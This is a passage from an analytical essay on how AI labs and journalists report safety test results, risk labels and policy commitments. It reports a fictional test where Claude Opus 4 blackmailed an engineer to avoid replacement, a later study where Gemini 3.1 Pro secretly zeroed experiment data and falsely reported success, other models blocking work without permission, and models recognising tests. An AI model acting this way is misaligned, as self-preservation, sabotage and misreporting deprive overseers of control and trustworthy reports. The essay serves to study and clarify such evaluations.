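Reporters could therefore quote the same card accurately and leave opposite impressions. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* quoted "rare and difficult to elicit" but never gave the 84 per cent figure. PC Gamer put that figure in its headline without the scenario.

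The BBC's headline mentions the planned removal, as does Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, but Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) includes no conditions. None of the three headlines mentions that the company was fictional or that the model had only two options. The BBC explained both, but only well down in its article.

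The BBC's article also made Anthropic's conclusion sound more reassuring by dropping the word "major". Anthropic had concluded that its concerns did not amount to a "major new risk". The BBC said in one paragraph that they did not represent fresh risks, although it quoted the original wording in the next.

PC Gamer's headline added that Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model. The finding came from Apollo Research, an outside testing company that had examined an early version of Opus 4 and compared it only with models it had studied before. Anthropic attributed most of the result to that version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, a problem it believed it had largely corrected before release.

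Some reporters did mention the test conditions. Shein (2025) wrote in the opening sentence of *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* that the model "engaged in simulated blackmail behavior" in a fictional scenario.

Anthropic faced a backlash for publishing the results. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) worried that the backlash would make other companies less open, and noted that OpenAI had recently released a model without a system card. She wanted labs to disclose such results with enough context for the public to understand them, and thought nobody had yet worked out how to do this.

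### Putting the conditions inside the sentence

A condition belongs in the main sentence if changing it would probably change the result. Scale, a company that supplies training data and tests models, ran similar blackmail tests soon after the release and got notably different results. Scale's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* explains that its tests used text alone, while Anthropic's model could operate a computer, and that Anthropic's instructions explicitly ruled out alternatives, such as appealing to the chief executive. Because the tests differed in both ways, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered, but the lack of alternatives is clearly too important to leave for a later paragraph.

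The table shows three ways to write the finding, and what remains if an editor quotes only the most convenient part.

| Draft | Likely quotation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84 per cent of runs. The engineer was fictional, and the model's only alternative was to accept replacement. | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84 per cent of runs. |
| In a fictional test with no third option, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84 per cent of runs. | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84 per cent of runs. |
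| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer rather than accept replacement in 84 per cent of runs of a test that allowed nothing else. | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer rather than accept replacement. |

An editor quoting the last draft would have to cut words from the middle of the sentence to hide that the engineer was fictional or that the model had a choice. Editors can do that, but it takes more effort than ending the quotation at a full stop. A lab could also offer its own headline, such as "Cornered in fictional test, AI chose blackmail over replacement".

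The rewrite omits the instruction to think about long-term goals and the model's preference for ethical methods when any were available, which makes the model look worse. It also omits that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than earlier models, and leaving that out makes the model look better. That comparison matters to anyone who wants to know whether the problem is growing, so it should come in the next sentence.

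The word "fictional" can also mislead readers into thinking that the result doesn't count. In a follow-up study, Anthropic found that the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. The company also reported that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. It put a note at the top of the introduction explaining that everything had happened in controlled simulations, but few people will copy that note along with the finding.

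### What later models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, whereas Opus 4 had blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent. The 96 per cent figure comes from the later study, so it doesn't mean that the earlier figure of 84 per cent rose. Gupta's *Anthropic fixes its 'evil' AI problem, explains why Claude resorted to blackmail* describes the original experiment but gives the 96 per cent as its result.

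Gupta also wrote that the behaviour "has been eliminated in current models", and heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that the problem was considered solved. A perfect score on one evaluation isn't enough evidence for either claim. In the system card for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from a related set of tests because the model often said it recognised them as tests. The company suspected that the model recognised them even when it didn't say so.

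Training can also raise a model's test score more than it improves the model's behavior in general. Anthropic found that training on scenarios very similar to its blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate assessment. Such training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic has since used broader training, including ethical advice and stories about well-behaved AIs, and reports that this carries over better to new situations.

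*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports several new failures in other simulations. In one, an AI company told its research assistant to go ahead with an experiment the assistant had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, for instance by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting success. Kimi K2.6 did something similar once, and the other ten models never did. Many of those ten blocked or altered the work without permission but then told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

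Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they adjusted the scenario while trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might fail in scenarios nobody has written yet.

A careful reassurance would therefore name the test: "Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on our blackmail test, which Haiku 4.5 may have recognised as a test."

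### No failures in 3,000 runs

A score of zero is also stronger evidence of a low failure rate after thousands of runs than after twenty. If a model never fails in 3,000 independent runs of a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A model with a true failure rate of p would have a (1 − p)^3000 chance of passing every run, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent and smaller when p is higher. The 95 per cent confidence means that a lab that always calculated its bounds this way would set them too low at most 5 per cent of the time.

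Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. For 20 runs this gives 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 14. So a model that never secretly interfered in 20 of Lynch and colleagues' runs might still do so up to about one time in seven. The ten models with clean records had 200 runs in total, which gives a bound of 1.5 per cent on their average rate, but one of them could be much worse than the rest.

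The bound can be far too low if the runs aren't independent. If the 3,000 runs consisted of 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times, and the model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the lab would have tested only 30 cases, and the bound would be about 10 per cent. The tests that Anthropic distrusted for Haiku 4.5 were many variants of three scenarios. Under the same extreme assumption, three clean cases would give a bound of 63 per cent.

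Even a valid bound on the failure rate applies only to the conditions of the test. It doesn't cover a different model version, weaker safeguards or a user who is trying hard to cause a failure. At a failure rate of just 0.1 per cent, a million similar uses would still produce about 1,000 failures.

The lab could write: "Version 2 never copied the files in 3,000 independent runs of this test with its safeguards on, so we estimate that it would do so less than once in 1,000 such runs." If the lab shortened this to "the model does not copy files", it would be claiming far more than it knows.

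### "Cannot rule out"

After the same 3,000 runs, the lab could truthfully write either that it had found no evidence of failures or that it could not rule them out. Most readers would find the first version reassuring and the second alarming.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Readers could understand this in at least five ways.

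| What a reader might conclude | What would confirm or exclude it |
|---|---|
| Early results came close to the threshold | The results, and how far they fell short |
| The tests were unfinished, or too easy to settle the question | Which tests remained, and when they would finish |
| OpenAI thought Astra was probably Critical and was softening the news | A rough probability |
| OpenAI had no particular worry and was being careful | The finding that prompted the statement |
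| OpenAI was advertising a powerful model | Costly precautions taken before it knew the answer |

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Readers who had taken the phrase as a serious warning rather than routine caution turned out to be right. But this doesn't show which meaning OpenAI intended in August, since further tests may have changed its view. To judge how often such a warning comes true, readers would need to know how many models have prompted the phrase and how many of those later crossed the threshold.

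The phrase "cannot rule out" is vague because it describes the limits of what a lab knows. A lab can truthfully use it for a danger with a 2 per cent chance, one with a 90 per cent chance, or one it hasn't tested for.

Anthropic used similar words more informatively in *Teaching Claude why*. It wrote that its auditing methods were "not yet sufficient to rule out" that Claude would choose to take catastrophic autonomous action, which at least identifies a specific weakness, the auditing. Gupta repeated the caveat but applied it to what might happen "as models grow more advanced", although Anthropic was writing about its recent models. Readers could easily think the doubt concerned only future ones.

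A lab can replace the phrase with the facts behind it. A hypothetical lab might write: "The model broke into 4 of our 10 practice networks. Our threshold for Critical is 8, but we haven't finished our two hardest tests, so we're using the safeguards for a Critical model until we do." Readers are unlikely to mistake this for a finding that the model is safe or that it has crossed the threshold.

### Words for probabilities

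Words for frequency are just as imprecise. Fortune (2025) wrote that Opus 4 "often" turned to blackmail in the fictional test, and Axios wrote that it had attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions". Tech Times' *Anthropic Says 'Evil AI' Narratives Influenced Claude's Blackmail Behavior in Early Tests* (2026) used "occasionally", which understates a rate of 84 per cent.

Most research on how people interpret such words comes from other fields. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings, such as at least 90 per cent for "very likely" and at most 10 per cent for "very unlikely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities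 the words conveyed. Many answers fell outside the official ranges, even among people who had the table of definitions in front of them.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Readers generally placed the words closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, so they read "very unlikely" as more probable than it was meant to be, and "very likely" as less probable. When the researchers put the numerical range next to the words, readers' answers moved closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between neighbouring terms, though this didn't remove the problem entirely.

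These participants judged sentences about the climate, so the size of the effect may differ for AI. If the pattern carries over, people will take a "very low" risk to be higher than the lab means and will barely notice the difference between "very low" and "low". The IPCC's scale would be little help to a lab, because an appalling risk, such as a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, would still count as "very unlikely".

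A lab could write "very low, by which we mean less than 1 chance in 1,000 over the next year", as long as it also specified the event. The best objection is that the lab may have no sound way to calculate such a figure, and readers may trust a rough guess because it looks precise. Giving a wide range and stating plainly that it rests on judgement would reduce that danger. Labels also involve guesswork, since whoever chooses "very low" has made at least a rough estimate.

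Giving a number also does not ensure that news reports will include the other conditions. PC Gamer's headline gave the 84 per cent figure correctly, but the figure was misleading without the scenario.

### When a risk label changes

For about ten months, Anthropic described the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used nearly the same words for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and on 24 July it still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low.

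The risk report of 14 August raised the rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. However, the company added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low.

So the label stayed the same in April, even though Anthropic thought the risk had risen, and changed in August, even though its main arguments had stayed the same. This can happen with any scale that has only a few steps. Suppose "very low" means less than 1 chance in 1,000. A rise from 1 to 9 in 10,000 wouldn't change the label, but a rise from 9 to 11 would.

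Readers naturally assume that a company changes a label because it has learned something bad. They see the old and new labels, but the reason is inside a 186-page report. Headlines can make this worse, since "raises risk" can mean either that a company has increased its estimate of the risk or that it has made the world more dangerous. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. It warns that the entries don't represent its official views. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), claims that an internal model called Model 2 will stay unreleased because of these increased concerns. Even thezvi, who read the report, could only list plausible reasons for that decision, such as that the model might be specialised for internal work.

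Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked unintended internet access in its own tests. Such an incident can be evidence about a lab's ability to notice problems, and a lab that makes this kind of discovery should trust its other assurances less. The Next Web was therefore only partly right to conclude that Anthropic had changed the rating to reflect uncertainty rather than new evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 0.05 per cent if the lab's argument is sound and 2 per cent if it contains a serious mistake. If the lab thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.07 per cent. If incidents lead the lab to raise that estimate to 10 per cent, the overall risk more than triples, even though the argument hasn't changed, to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.25 per cent.

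thezvi agreed that uncertainty alone justified "low", and would have chosen that rating even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's claims. He didn't accept them all. Within the company, the decision was "genuinely contested", according to a review that Anthropic had Mythos 5 write with access to internal messages. A summary of the best argument on each side would have told readers more than the label did.

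The same report changes another risk label for a quite different reason. Anthropic discovered that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, so it corrected its February rating for that kind of risk from "very low" to "low". This specific gap in its safeguards already existed when it published the original rating. The labels are the same as those for misalignment, so anyone who compares only the labels will miss the difference in cause.

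In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the misalignment risk "low, but not negligible", omitting the "very" before "low". Readers who relied on that article would have seen no change when Anthropic rated the risk "low" in August.

Readers can also associate a risk level with the wrong danger. In its 2025 article on Opus 4, Axios reported that Anthropic had classed the model as Level 3 on a four-point scale, then described the blackmail test. Axios explained that the level was largely about nuclear and biological weapons, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the model was rated Level 3 because of the blackmail.

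A summary should state the direction of a change in risk, the new level and the reason. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) gives the first two, reporting that two threats had moved up in severity "though neither climbed above 'low'". Anthropic could have included the reason in its own headline finding by writing, "We now rate misalignment risk as low instead of very low, because incidents in our cyber tests have made us less sure of arguments that still point to very low."

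If every increase in a risk rating brings alarming headlines, labs will be reluctant to raise one until the evidence is overwhelming, and a rating that never changes may only mean that the lab is avoiding publicity. Readers should want a lab to raise a rating when it loses confidence in its own arguments for the lower one, as Anthropic did here.

### Reporting standards

Several researchers have proposed a common format for test results, so that each lab doesn't have to decide for itself which conditions to mention. The most detailed proposal for dangerous capabilities is *STREAM (ChemBio): A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025). The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template for labs to fill in.

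STREAM so far covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks a lab to explain what each test measures, how that relates to a real threat, how testers built and graded the test, and which version of the model they used. The lab should also describe how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, report the uncertainty in the results, and compare the model's performance with people's. It should then explain how the results influenced its conclusion about the risk.

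Most of these questions also make sense for other tests. The table applies some of them to the 2025 blackmail finding and to the secret-interference test by Lynch and colleagues, several of whom work with Anthropic.

| Question | Blackmail test, 2025 | Secret interference test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How did testers build it? | A one-paragraph description | A description of the method, with all 240 transcripts |
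| How many runs? | No number beside the rate | 20 for each model |
| How uncertain is the rate? | Not stated | 95 per cent intervals |
| Who graded the runs? | Not stated | GPT-5.5 |
| How do other models compare? | Earlier models did it less often, with no rates | Results for 12 models |
| What follows from it? | No major new risk from the model overall | The behaviour recurs in one model, but 20 runs are too few to rank models |

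The later write-up is much easier to check. For instance, a reader can calculate that 11 cases in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 34 and 74 per cent. The 84 per cent figure has no run count, so nobody can calculate its margin of error, even though it looks more exact. Lynch and colleagues note that their intervals don't account for grading mistakes by GPT-5.5.

A lab could answer every question in a standard and still run a poor test. A completed template also wouldn't stop an editor from shortening the result, because its readers will mostly be specialists. But those specialists can check a headline against it, and they will notice an empty box for the number of runs much more easily than a number missing from a paragraph.

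If publishing a test's questions would help somebody build a weapon or let a future model train on the answers, a lab can publish one harmless sample question and the total number of questions, and show the full set to a reviewer it trusts.

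## Stating policies and promises

Labs also describe what they will do in future, and some of these statements commit them much more firmly than others. When a lab states an intention, it reports its current plans and can change them without breaking its word. A conditional policy obliges the lab to act if something specific happens, while a binding promise obliges it to act in any case. The examples in the table are invented.

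| Kind of statement | Example | When the lab has broken its word |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | We plan to have outsiders test our models. | Only if it never had such a plan |
| Conditional policy | If a model can break into a bank's network, we will have outsiders test it. | If such a model goes untested |
| Binding promise | We will have outsiders test every model we release before 2028. | If any model goes untested |

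The headline "Lab to let outsiders test its AI" could describe a lab's forecast, plan or promise. The word "will" makes the confusion worse, because English speakers use it for all three. A lab also has little reason to correct people who admire it for a promise it hasn't made.

Real policies mix these kinds of statement. In one table cell of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says it "will maintain or improve" its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also says it expects to meet the standard it recommends to the whole industry, but can't guarantee this.

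### Anthropic and the frontier

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had also kept its first Claude model from the public in 2022, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Many people who worried about AI risk took this to mean that Anthropic would never advance the frontier, meaning the best performance any lab has reached. Some said the company's leaders had given them stronger assurances in private. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its rivals on most common benchmarks. Critics accused the company of silently dropping a promise.

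Anyone who found such a binding promise in the published text misread it. Anthropic had expressed a wish, and used it to explain why it kept some research to itself. In the same document, it argued that safety researchers need access to very capable models, which doesn't sound like a plan to stay behind.

The critics have a better case when they object to Anthropic's silence. Holding a model back in 2022 and advertising a lead in 2024 are different policies, and Anthropic didn't announce the change with a dated notice, as it does for changes to its safety framework. Outsiders can't judge the private assurances, because there is no text to check and a listener can easily remember a hope as a promise.

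Anthropic's current position isn't much clearer. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, discussed above, included the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". But according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei admitted in November 2026 that a company can still set a good example from second place.

### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI far more capable than humans. It pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. People tended to remember this as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. When Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company hadn't delivered, it described the pledge in its headline as "20% of its computing power".

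The words "to date" limit OpenAI's pledge to 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units and the total grew to 1,000 by 2027. The pledge would still be for 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total, but a reader who forgot the words "to date" would expect 200.

Even a careful reader couldn't work out how much computing the team should get. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, it might have meant 20,000 of them for all four years, or a fifth of one year's use of the chips spread over four years, which comes to 5,000 at a time. The announcement also didn't make clear whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it at the end.

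Fortune's sources said that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's share never came close to 20 per cent. OpenAI disbanded the team that same month, after both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The popular version of the pledge was therefore a misreading, and the original was ambiguous. OpenAI could still argue that the four years weren't over and that other teams were doing safety research. But it could have settled most of the dispute by publishing how much computing power it had promised and how much it had provided. Without those figures, readers had to rely on anonymous sources.

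### The pause in Anthropic's safety framework

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

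Version 3.0 dropped that general commitment in February 2026, and Anthropic announced the policy change. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had ditched its defining safety promise, and the introduction to the new version, discussed above, largely supports this.

The old commitment was never quite as firm as many people thought. Readers who took it as absolute had missed a warning in earlier versions that Anthropic might loosen its requirements if a competitor went ahead without comparable safeguards. But Anthropic didn't claim that this had happened, and it conceded that the situation it feared, in which careless developers set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

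Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes the interview and repeats TIME's observation that the company's leaders had for years cited the promise as evidence that they would resist commercial pressure. GovAI thought Anthropic was better off being honest about its constraints than keeping commitments it wouldn't follow, but feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first.

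Anthropic kept some narrower commitments, which depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them overall, and delay if necessary |
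| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | Nothing specific |

Anthropic justified the change by citing the last situation, which may well be the most likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover. This is only an intention to consider pausing, so Anthropic could keep its word by discussing a pause and deciding against it.

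The first two commitments depend on the phrase "highly capable", and Anthropic has changed its definition. In version 3.0, the phrase meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the actual pace of progress.

Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have doubled the pace relative to what would otherwise have happened, but Anthropic specifies that this wouldn't meet the threshold. It reasons that progress in such a case might simply continue at the same rate, while the threshold is meant to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but someone who compared only the lists of commitments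 in the two versions wouldn't notice that their trigger had changed.

### The supposed call for a pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark on the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI.

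SiliconANGLE (2026) ran the headline "Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control". Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) made the same claim in its title. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an academic reading, made the same mistake and said that Anthropic had called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. It also attributed to the essay a warning that AI could start improving itself within two years, although the essay's timeline dates that step "20XX?".

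Favaro and Clark made statements of different strength. They thought slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and they wanted the world to have the option. They said Anthropic would help develop ways for labs to verify that others had really stopped. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would" slow down or pause, provided other leading developers verifiably did so too. Their firmest promise was that Anthropic would organise discussions in the coming months and publish the results.

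None of this is a call to pause now, so the headlines were a misreading. Favaro and Clark explain that a credible pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". They don't propose answers, as one would expect if they weren't proposing a pause. After the essay came out, Clark told CNN that Anthropic had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it".

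The accurate version is short, so lack of space doesn't explain the mistake. The Irish Times (2026) needed only the words "plan to" to correct the claim, reporting that Anthropic was calling for a "plan to pause AI development if society struggles to manage the technology". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) also kept the condition, adding "if risks grow". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* used the simplest wording, reporting that the leading companies "should be ready to slow down". To Vima, a Greek newspaper, carried a Wall Street Journal report that quoted the careful wording, but the article's web address contained "urges global pause".

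Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence blamed Anthropic for the misreading. They argued that the company had chosen vague language so that worried readers would see a call for restraint while investors would see no threat to growth. The essay does allow both interpretations of the company's attitude, but it explains in some detail why Anthropic wouldn't stop alone. Being able to stop later is also useful to people who don't want to stop now.

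The misreading could also hurt Anthropic. Someone who believed the June headlines would see every model the company released that summer as hypocrisy. That charge became stronger after September, when Amodei did call for a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Critics comparing the company's statements with its actions need to check when each statement was made.

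### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework became a legal question after the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as High in cyber capability, the level below Critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

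OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't believe the model had that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI may have broken the law if the Midas Project's interpretation is right, but the company had a different interpretation and was confident that it had complied.

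OpenAI admitted that the text was ambiguous, so it would be unfair to call the Midas Project's interpretation a misreading. OpenAI deserves some credit for explaining its own interpretation in the model's system card instead of waiting for an accusation. But the explanation would have been much more convincing if OpenAI had clarified the rule before it had a model the rule might apply to. It shouldn't expect outsiders to give it the benefit of the doubt when it wrote the rule, interpreted it and gained from the interpretation.

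The law may also discourage clear promises, since a company can be fined more easily for breaking a specific rule than a vague one. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. Readers therefore need to look beyond the policy, which gets most of the attention, to learn what the company must do by law.

### Promises to the White House

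In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI at the White House's request. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept them. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

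The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, but it had signed only in July 2024 and had much less time than the others.

A company got a point if the researchers found enough public evidence that it had done what the indicator required, and a zero if they didn't. A company that got a zero may have broken its promise or kept it without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish information.

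Nobody can convert the scores into a rate of broken promises, because the researchers had no way to know, even roughly, what share of the companies that keep a promise publish evidence of it. Suppose that 80 out of 100 companies keep a promise, and that the other 20 publish no evidence. If 30 per cent of the 80 publish evidence, 76 companies will score zero, and 56 of those (74 per cent) will have kept their promise. If 90 per cent of the 80 publish evidence, 28 companies will score zero, and only 8 of those (29 per cent) will have kept it.

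The problem is worst for the commitment to protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. A company can have good reasons not to describe its security measures. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. Palantir seems to account for the whole difference. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the table gives it 100 per cent. Changing its score from zero to 100 per cent raises the average of the sixteen companies from 16.7 to 22.9 per cent.

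High scores can be misleading too. The companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several got full marks because they don't make models that produce either. The eight that make such models averaged 84 per cent. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

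The two researchers who scored each company agreed on only 76 per cent of their initial scores, and they attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, the companies commit "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, without specifying how much power would be enough. The public can't be expected to know whether a company has kept such a promise if two specialists with the same rubric can disagree about it.

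Wang and colleagues defend their reliance on public evidence by pointing out that the companies made these promises publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also found that at least one company had met each security indicator, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves. They recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. Anthropic already lists its commitments beside its actions on a web page, though it decides for itself what counts.

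### Flexibility and credit

Labs argue that they can't make detailed promises about a technology that changes every few months, and they have some evidence for this. Anthropic once required itself to fully assess its models every three months, and later found that this schedule led its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. It extended the interval to six months and allowed other changes in its methods. Keeping its original promise would have meant doing worse safety work.

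Critics reply that vague promises let a company get credit without taking on an obligation. Anthropic now often asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and its own leaders usually decide whether the argument is strong. An outsider would probably struggle to prove that the company had broken such a rule.

The credit can be valuable. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is a good way to spread a practice that Anthropic keeps. But if Anthropic later drops it, the recruits have already joined, and may have turned down an employer that promised less but would have kept its word.

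Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. A lab may not know which tests it will need next year, so it has good reason to keep its methods flexible. But keeping readers unsure whether a sentence is a plan or a promise, or whether they will be told about a change, doesn't make anyone safer. The lab knows which of its sentences are promises, and it can commit to announcing a change even when it can't commit to a particular test.

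### Marking what a statement means

A reader needs to know whom a commitment binds, what triggers it, when it expires and how the lab will announce a change. The table applies these questions to four of the statements discussed above.

| Statement | Whom it binds | Trigger | Expiry | Notice of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge | OpenAI | None, it applied at once | After four years | None promised |
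| White House commitments | Each company that signed | A model more powerful than existing ones | When regulations cover the same issues | None promised |
| Anthropic's commitment to delay if it leads | Anthropic | A highly capable model and a clear lead | When it no longer believes it has a significant lead | A new version, published by the day it takes effect |
| Anthropic's June 2026 statement on pausing | Nobody yet | A verified slowdown by other leading developers | Not stated | None promised |

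Even the White House commitments did not cover the same models for every company. The version that companies signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A weaker developer could therefore release a model that only the September version covered.

Labs most often leave out notice of changes, which is probably the easiest item to promise. Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0, so critics have no chance to object first. SB 53 gives companies even longer, up to 30 days after a major change, to publish the new framework and explain why it changed. A public change log makes the differences easier to find, but Anthropic lists marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 and not for 3.0,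 which changed the most.

A lab that wants its promise to stay clear when quoted could write: "Until the end of 2027, we will not release a model that can break into a bank's network unless an outside tester has approved it. We will announce any change to this rule 60 days in advance." If it isn't ready to promise that much, it could write: "We currently plan to use outside testers, but we may change this plan without notice." Most press officers would dislike publishing the second version, but it would keep the lab from getting credit for a promise it hasn't made.

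Labs can also make clear that a goal is not a promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves a goal from February 2026 to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, explained how it would measure success and wrote that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It reported completing the goal on 6 October. Anthropic graded its own work, so the report isn't independent proof of success, but readers could tell in advance what the company was trying to do and how confident it was.

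Amodei's November 2026 announcements show why each measure needs its own label. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) puts his proposals for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary actions under separate headings, which helps readers distinguish what he wants governments to require from what the company is doing itself. The voluntary actions also differ from one another. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model until January, paused the general release of new advanced models, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones.

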